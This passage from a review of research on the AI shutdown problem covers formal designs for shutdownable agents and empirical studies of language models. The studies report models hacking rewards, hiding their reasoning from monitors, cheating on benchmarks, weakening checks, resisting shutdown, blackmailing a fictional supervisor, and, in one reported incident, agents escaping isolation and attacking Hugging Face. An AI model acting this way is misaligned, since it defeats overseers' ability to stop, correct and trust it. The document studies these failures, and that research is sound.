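Carey later worked with Everitt on what it means for people to be in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a chatbot that aims to keep people talking. It can influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it can evade the request by opening a new chat window. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it satisfies three conditions:

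- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down whenever the human asks, and so do any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than shutdown.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would give the human an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

Without caution, a chatbot could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by becoming the only record of a user's medical history.

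Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent obeys, so the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down. Caution means that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least 0.

An agent might instead work out for itself when to stop. A chatbot could, for example, trick users into giving the opposite of the instruction they should give, and then do the opposite of what they say. It would stop at exactly the right times, but a user who came to care only about being obeyed could not make it obey. Carey and Everitt prove that this cannot happen if the agent is obedient and its users are vigilant. People would then do at least as well as under shutdown even if their values changed, provided the change didn't make them less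 vigilant.

They also examine Jessica Taylor's proposal, *causal indifference*, which deals with machines that the agent builds. The agent adds up its expected reward in two imagined cases, one in which the human lets it continue and one in which the human tells it to stop. It treats the human's instruction as something it can't influence. Suppose a robot is building a conveyor belt, and adding a stop circuit would reduce its reward by 1 in normal use but prevent a loss of 100 if someone pressed the button. An agent with Armstrong's kind of indifference leaves the circuit out because it plans as though nobody will press the button. A causally indifferent agent that weights the two cases equally includes it, but has no incentive to tell people what they need to know to give the right instruction.

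The main objection to the definitions is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt concede this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or penalising irreversible effects. It is an open question how closely these would approximate vigilance and caution, and the proof requires vigilance with probability 1.

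### Agents that don't compare long runs with short ones

As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, Thornley proved in 2024 that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to cause one. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

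Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). Such an agent may prefer one ten-hour run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-hour run and a two-hour run. This differs from valuing the two runs equally, because an agent that did so would choose the ten-hour run if someone added a small bonus to it. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead to an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

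Suppose the warehouse robot can carry one box if the operator shuts it down early and three if not, and it expects an early shutdown with probability 0.9. Tampering with the switch would lower this to 0.1 but cost the robot half a box's worth of time:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Tamper with it | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

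An ordinary agent compares 1.2 with 2.3 and tampers. Thornley's agent compares the entries within each column, finds that tampering is worse in both, and leaves the switch alone. If tampering caused no loss, the agent would have no reason to avoid it. It also has no direct reason to make its successors obedient, though it wouldn't accept a loss to hide disobedient ones.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extend a method for training agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts to larger learning agents and language models. The method lowers an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to pick a length at random and then do its best within it. In the gridworld tests, the agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the run. They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. An even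 choice between two lengths scores 1 bit, while a 90–10 split scores 0.47. They measure usefulness by the coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents come close to the maximum on both measures.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that longer runs are often better for people too. If a short run allows one coin and a long run 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

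*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines missing preferences with the off-switch game. In this version, the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown, and its preferences about the task must not affect its preferences about the shutdown command. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no amount of one good can make up for another, higher-ranked good.

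### Obedience ranked above the task

Nayebi, who proved that a single reward function can't meet all five requirements, approximates such a ranking with five separate scores. From most to least important, they cover waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that it never gains by sacrificing a safety score for task reward.

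For example, let the task score range from −10 to 10 and give the five scores weights of 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1, so waiting is worth 2 more. By acting, the agent could gain at most 1.2 in truthfulness, 0.5 in side effects and 0.2 on the task, a total of 1.9, which is less than the 2 it would lose. Nayebi proves that in a single round, with suitable weights, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, and pursues the task only within those limits. To meet the requirement about successors, the designers make every new agent inherit the same five scores.

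Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly, but the conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin, the amount by which obeying a rule beats breaking it, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task is counted at its maximum. In the example, the smallest margin is the 0.1 by which waiting beats acting, and the sum is 2.9, so γ would have to be below about 0.017. Other weights don't help much, because the weight conditions force the sum to be at least five times the smallest margin, which means γ must always be below 1/11. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, whose γ is 0.9.

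Even for such short-sighted agents, the bound on the probability of a violation grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 1/12, it contains a factor of about 22,600 for five rounds and 5.6 billion for ten, so the errors in the learned scores would have to be tiny to keep the bound small.

There are also practical objections. An agent that always waits for approval needs someone to approve every action. And the truthfulness score measures only whether each statement is true, so an agent could win approval by choosing which true statements to make. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that a penalty for deception encourages an agent to look for ways to influence people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

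Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible.

### What descends from the 2016 paper

Few of these proposals take their method from Orseau and Armstrong. Those that do so most directly are El Mhamdi and colleagues' theory for several learners, Langlois and Everitt's analysis of overrides, and the reward-tampering design in which an agent ignores future changes to its reward function. All three use the idea that a learning or planning rule can leave an intervention out of its calculations.

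Other work cites the 2016 paper but has a different starting point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who call its results complementary to their own, ask when the best policy lets a person switch the robot off, while Orseau and Armstrong ask when switching it off leaves its learning undisturbed. Carey and Everitt describe interruptibility as a form of utility indifference for tasks with many steps, but they build their own definitions from causal diagrams and the 2015 requirements. Nayebi presents the impossibility proof as a generalisation of both earlier papers, but objects that interruptibility does not ensure honesty or obedient successors. Nayebi's design extends the off-switch game.

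Thornley's agents resemble safely interruptible ones more closely, since they ignore how likely each shutdown time is, much as Q-learning ignores the chance of an override. But Thornley achieves this by removing preferences, using theory from work on rational choice.

### The sceptical case

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad questions one of the main reasons for this research. Thorstad distinguishes ordinary resistance to shutdown from the *catastrophic shutdown problem*, in which an agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe resists a request to stop. Thorstad argues that neither theory nor evidence yet shows that such agents are hard to avoid, and counts Orseau and Armstrong's result among those suggesting that they are not.

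Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people should change its plans when it receives one.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave another argument in 2023, about an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. If a reward function fits the training and favours shutdown in the new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to will make a patient enough agent prefer to stay on. If there are nine such states and training leaves all these reward functions equally likely, the chance that the agent accepts shutdown is only about one in ten. Thorstad replies that training doesn't leave them equally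 likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that we can infer little about what an agent will do from what most rearrangements of its values would favour.

The best reply to Thorstad starts from Carey's objection. An agent treats an urgent request as evidence of disaster only if its beliefs allow for the disaster and it thinks the person may know better. People most need the shutdown button when the designers have given the agent wrong beliefs about what people value, but such an agent may dismiss the request as a mistake.

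Concern for people may not be enough either. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with a correct welfare goal still gains by making a human veto less likely if it regards that goal as settled and sees no value in correction. It need not harm most people, because only a few hold the veto. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some language-model agents carried on even after verifying that a shutdown request was genuine.

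These replies show how an agent could resist a justified request, but they don't show that the result would be a catastrophe. Thorstad is right that this stronger conclusion needs further argument. Whether the result would be catastrophic affects how much performance designers should give up for a design like Thornley's. If a robot ignores the off switch to finish moving boxes, the fault is worth fixing, but fixing it may not justify halving the robot's output.

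## Evidence from language models

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train them to answer questions and carry out tasks, and many now work as agents that write code and run programs. These agents sometimes get high scores without doing the work, and sometimes keep going after someone asks them to stop. The 2017 theory of corrupted rewards fits the first problem fairly well, but the 2016 theorems barely apply to the second.

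### Why the interruption theorems do not apply

According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

In one common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r_i with the group's average r̄. In its simplest form, it changes the policy in the direction

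$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(\text{actions in attempt } i),$$

which makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a coding agent attempts a task four times. Three attempts succeed and earn 1, but the operator stops the fourth, which earns 0. The average is 0.75, so each successful attempt gets a weight of 0.25 and the stopped one gets −0.75. If the operator stops the agent mainly when it opens a certain database, the agent will learn to avoid the database, much as the robot trained with Sarsa learned to stay indoors. If the agent could have ignored the request to stop, training will also make it less likely to obey next time. Q-learning avoids this because its update uses the value of the best next action, regardless of which action follows, but the policy gradient has no such term.

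Developers could instead reward the agent for stopping, but then they would have to avoid setting that reward too low or too high, which is the problem indifference methods were meant to solve.

The Q-learning theorem also requires the agent to visit every state infinitely often. A language model's state is all the text in its context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it processes), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens, so a model rarely receives the same long text twice.

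The interruptions also differ. Orseau and Armstrong's override replaces the agent's action while it is learning, and the agent cannot refuse. A language model usually receives a shutdown request as text in the middle of a task, after its training has ended, and can comply or refuse. Tests of such requests therefore measure whether a model obeys, which is closer to Soares and colleagues' idea of corrigibility than to safe interruptibility.

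### Reward hacking during training

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward tampering* is a narrower category in which the agent changes the reward function or feeds it false information.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, describes a harmless case from real training. OpenAI wanted to give its models a "nerdy" personality and built a reward model to score their answers for it. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, which made the habit stronger. As with the boat in the lagoon, the observed reward was too high for some behavior, and the models learned that behavior without tampering with anything.

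In more worrying cases, OpenAI's models have written out plans to fool the tests that scored them during training. Developers can have a second model read this reasoning and flag such plans, but Rogero warns that if they also penalise the model for what the monitor finds, it may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. Uesato and colleagues' agent similarly learned to get past the tampering detector. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention in *CheatBench* that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned, among other things, to add excessive disclaimers because these raised their honesty score.

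These observations come from real training, so they don't depend on an artificial test. But the companies decide what to publish, and a handful of cases is too few to estimate how often such things happen.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, in a controlled training experiment, of what reward hacking can lead to. As Phan and colleagues summarise this work, rewarding a model for simpler forms of gaming can lead it to tamper with its reward. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is one of the milder forms. The experiment shows that the step from gaming to tampering is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

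In late 2025, Anthropic studied reward hacking in conditions closer to its real training. Rogero reports that models that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that hacking was allowed, so that it could hack without disobeying. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. Nobody fully understands why it works, and later research has found gaps in it.

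The 2017 theory doesn't predict this spread from one task to others. In a corrupt reward MDP, the only harm when an agent settles in the shower is the loss of the true reward it could have earned elsewhere. A language model uses the same network for every task, so what it learns from one faulty test can change how it behaves on other tasks.

### Does the model follow the grader or the developer?

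Everitt and colleagues' RL agent maximises observed reward, while their CR agent tries to maximise true reward. When the reward is correct, the two may behave identically, so developers can't tell from good behaviour which kind they have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

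The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy should break the promise less often than the second if the model follows its developers' wishes, and more often if it follows the grader.

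They applied this to two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a real training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% rate was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. It became honest only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

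Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for trivial programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please one particular authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

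This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model more like the RL agent, but it has limits. The checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers normally add, the upward trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and the documents may have favoured one authority in ways the researchers did not notice. The results also cover only coding tasks, where graders are especially prominent.

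The language model results also show a different kind of failure from the one in the 2017 proofs, where the agent fails because it can't work out the true reward from the readings it gets. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which resembles the learning from stories that Everitt and colleagues recommended. The late checkpoint's written reasoning often mentioned the conflict between the promise and the grader, but the model still broke the promise, so more information about what people want would not have helped it.

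### How often models cheat in tests

*CheatBench* measures cheating in ten kinds of work, including mathematics, protein design and board games. In most of the tasks, the instructions make clear that the user expects honest work, and a clue in the files points to a way to cheat. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but using it does.

The average rates for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's protein designs would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at them, then opened the colleague's file in its next step.

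Two short reminders had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Original instructions | With a request to do its own work | With "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Much of the problem with GPT-6 Astra seems to come from how it interprets what the user allows. That explanation is weaker for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which still cheated in most cases when explicitly told not to.

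In several of the tasks, honest work can never pass. The program that checks protein designs, for example, accepts only sequences that the researchers planted, and the one that checks a jigsaw puzzle rejects the correct number of pieces. These percentages therefore show what agents do when honest attempts keep failing, not how they behave in ordinary work. The percentages also depend on the software the model runs in. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases in its maker's own software and in 97% in a general-purpose alternative.

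Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had all scored higher on *CheatBench* than on this test, but Opus 5.5 scored far below the other two on both.

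Even the lowest of these rates may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents "meet chances like these many times a day". If an agent cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities, and each opportunity is independent, it has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the probability is 98%.

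Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found lower cheating rates, from 0% to 13.9%, in an older group of 13 models. Its tasks let models skip checks, infer answers from stray information or tamper with the functions that evaluate them. Only the last is clearly reward tampering, so a general cheating rate doesn't measure how often models tamper with rewards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where a model may attack only certain targets. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to break the rules at least sometimes, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. An automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they didn't reliably admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written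 reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

### Cheating outside the tests

Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a research organisation, of conversations in which programmers used coding agents for real work. The study looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of cases as severe. Nobody had planted an opportunity to cheat in these conversations, which makes the finding more relevant to everyday use than a benchmark score. But the conversations don't provide a controlled comparison that could show why the agents did it.

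*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another made contact, reached the open internet and tried to evade the program that scored them. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators thought the agents' main goal was to learn how the scoring program worked.

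That closely resembles the first step in Cohen and colleagues' argument, in which an advanced agent investigates what determines its reward. The later steps, in which the agent takes lasting control and removes anyone who might interfere, did not happen. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before anyone there knew where it came from.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how they gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. If the model still managed to answer later problems, it had resisted shutdown.

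When given no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

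Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that conflicting instructions explained much of this. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which mattered more. In their own version of the test, they counted anything except an immediate shutdown as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown and in 84% when told to allow it. When the instructions clearly put shutdown first, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even after learning that the machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace it. With the original wording, it also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the task.

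A small follow-up on the blog of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both versions with o4-mini. Under one of Palisade's original prompts, which already told the model to allow a shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had found resistance in 23% of a larger sample. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, o4-mini never resisted, but zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

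Given these results, a general wish to survive is an unlikely explanation for the resistance in this test, because a model with such a wish would have had at least as much reason to resist after finishing its task. But Omohundro's chess robot had no such wish either, and resisted being unplugged only so that it could keep winning games. Schlatter and colleagues' title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, attributes resistance to the same kind of cause.

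DeepMind's clarified instructions work a little like Nayebi's design, which ranks obedience above the task, but they state the ranking in a sentence that the model has to understand and follow. The problem returns if an operator forgets the sentence or a model gives it too little weight. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes, more sceptically, that we can learn little about catastrophes from one experiment with harmless maths problems.

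### Shutdown requests in ordinary programming work

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) uses recordings of agents at work rather than a single specially built task. Biyani and colleagues cut each recording off at some point and inserted a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its authorised operator.

They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench, which consists of software bugs, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-chat, which contains real conversations between developers and coding agents. Six different requests at ten points in each recording made 63,000 tests. The researchers also ran a smaller version on the first two collections without the signature check. The table shows how often each model failed to stop:

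| Model | SWE-bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | SWE-chat, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |
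| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% |

Four of the seven models nearly always stopped when the check was available. Without it, most models failed more often, but some of those failures may have been sensible because the model couldn't know who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also tested for the opposite mistake by hiding unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. Orseau and Armstrong had avoided this problem by letting the designers fix the triggers in advance, whereas a model that receives requests as text has to work out who sent them.

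Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In the SWE-chat sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing or submitting their work as the reason. Others misread the request. Kimi K3, for example, treated a message saying that the token budget was almost gone and telling the agent to stop as a reason to hurry. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures whose stated reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the postpone action, which looks more like a mistake with the controls than resistance.

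Each test also recorded only the model's response to one request, and the harness blocked any further work on the task. These tests therefore can't show whether an agent would keep going after a second request, or whether it would try to prevent the request from being made. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an earlier experiment that did examine prevention, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and then blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down.

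Evidence from real use is thinner here than for cheating. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213. In about 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but didn't, what was missing was mostly the technical means to do it. This is a reason to build better off switches, but it isn't evidence that the systems resisted being stopped.

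### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it treats the situation as a puzzle. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's reasoning sometimes suggested that the shutdown message was a trick and that the real challenge was to finish the maths problems despite it. A high rate of resistance in such a test may be weak evidence of how a model would respond to a real shutdown.

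The opposite error, mistaking a reward-seeking model for a well-meaning one, is harder to detect. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts in which models noticed a conflict between a grader and a user and concluded that it was a test. One sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that, so it gave the answer a well-meaning model would give, but for the reason the test was designed to expose. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Højmark and colleagues reduced the problem by teaching the models about the grader through training documents, so the test did not have to mention the grader's preferences. The models could still have suspected that the coding tasks were tests.

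In *CheatBench*, agents that voiced suspicion that their honesty was being tested cheated in 75% of cases, compared with 62% for the rest. Suspicion therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but the comparison can't show how it affects a given agent, because agents that voice it may differ in other ways and some may suspect a test without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of awareness of a grader, even though neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

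Tests built from real work may be harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For the SWE-chat sessions it was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, so the request itself made the sessions look much more like tests. However, the judges also gave transcripts from real use a high average, 0.81.
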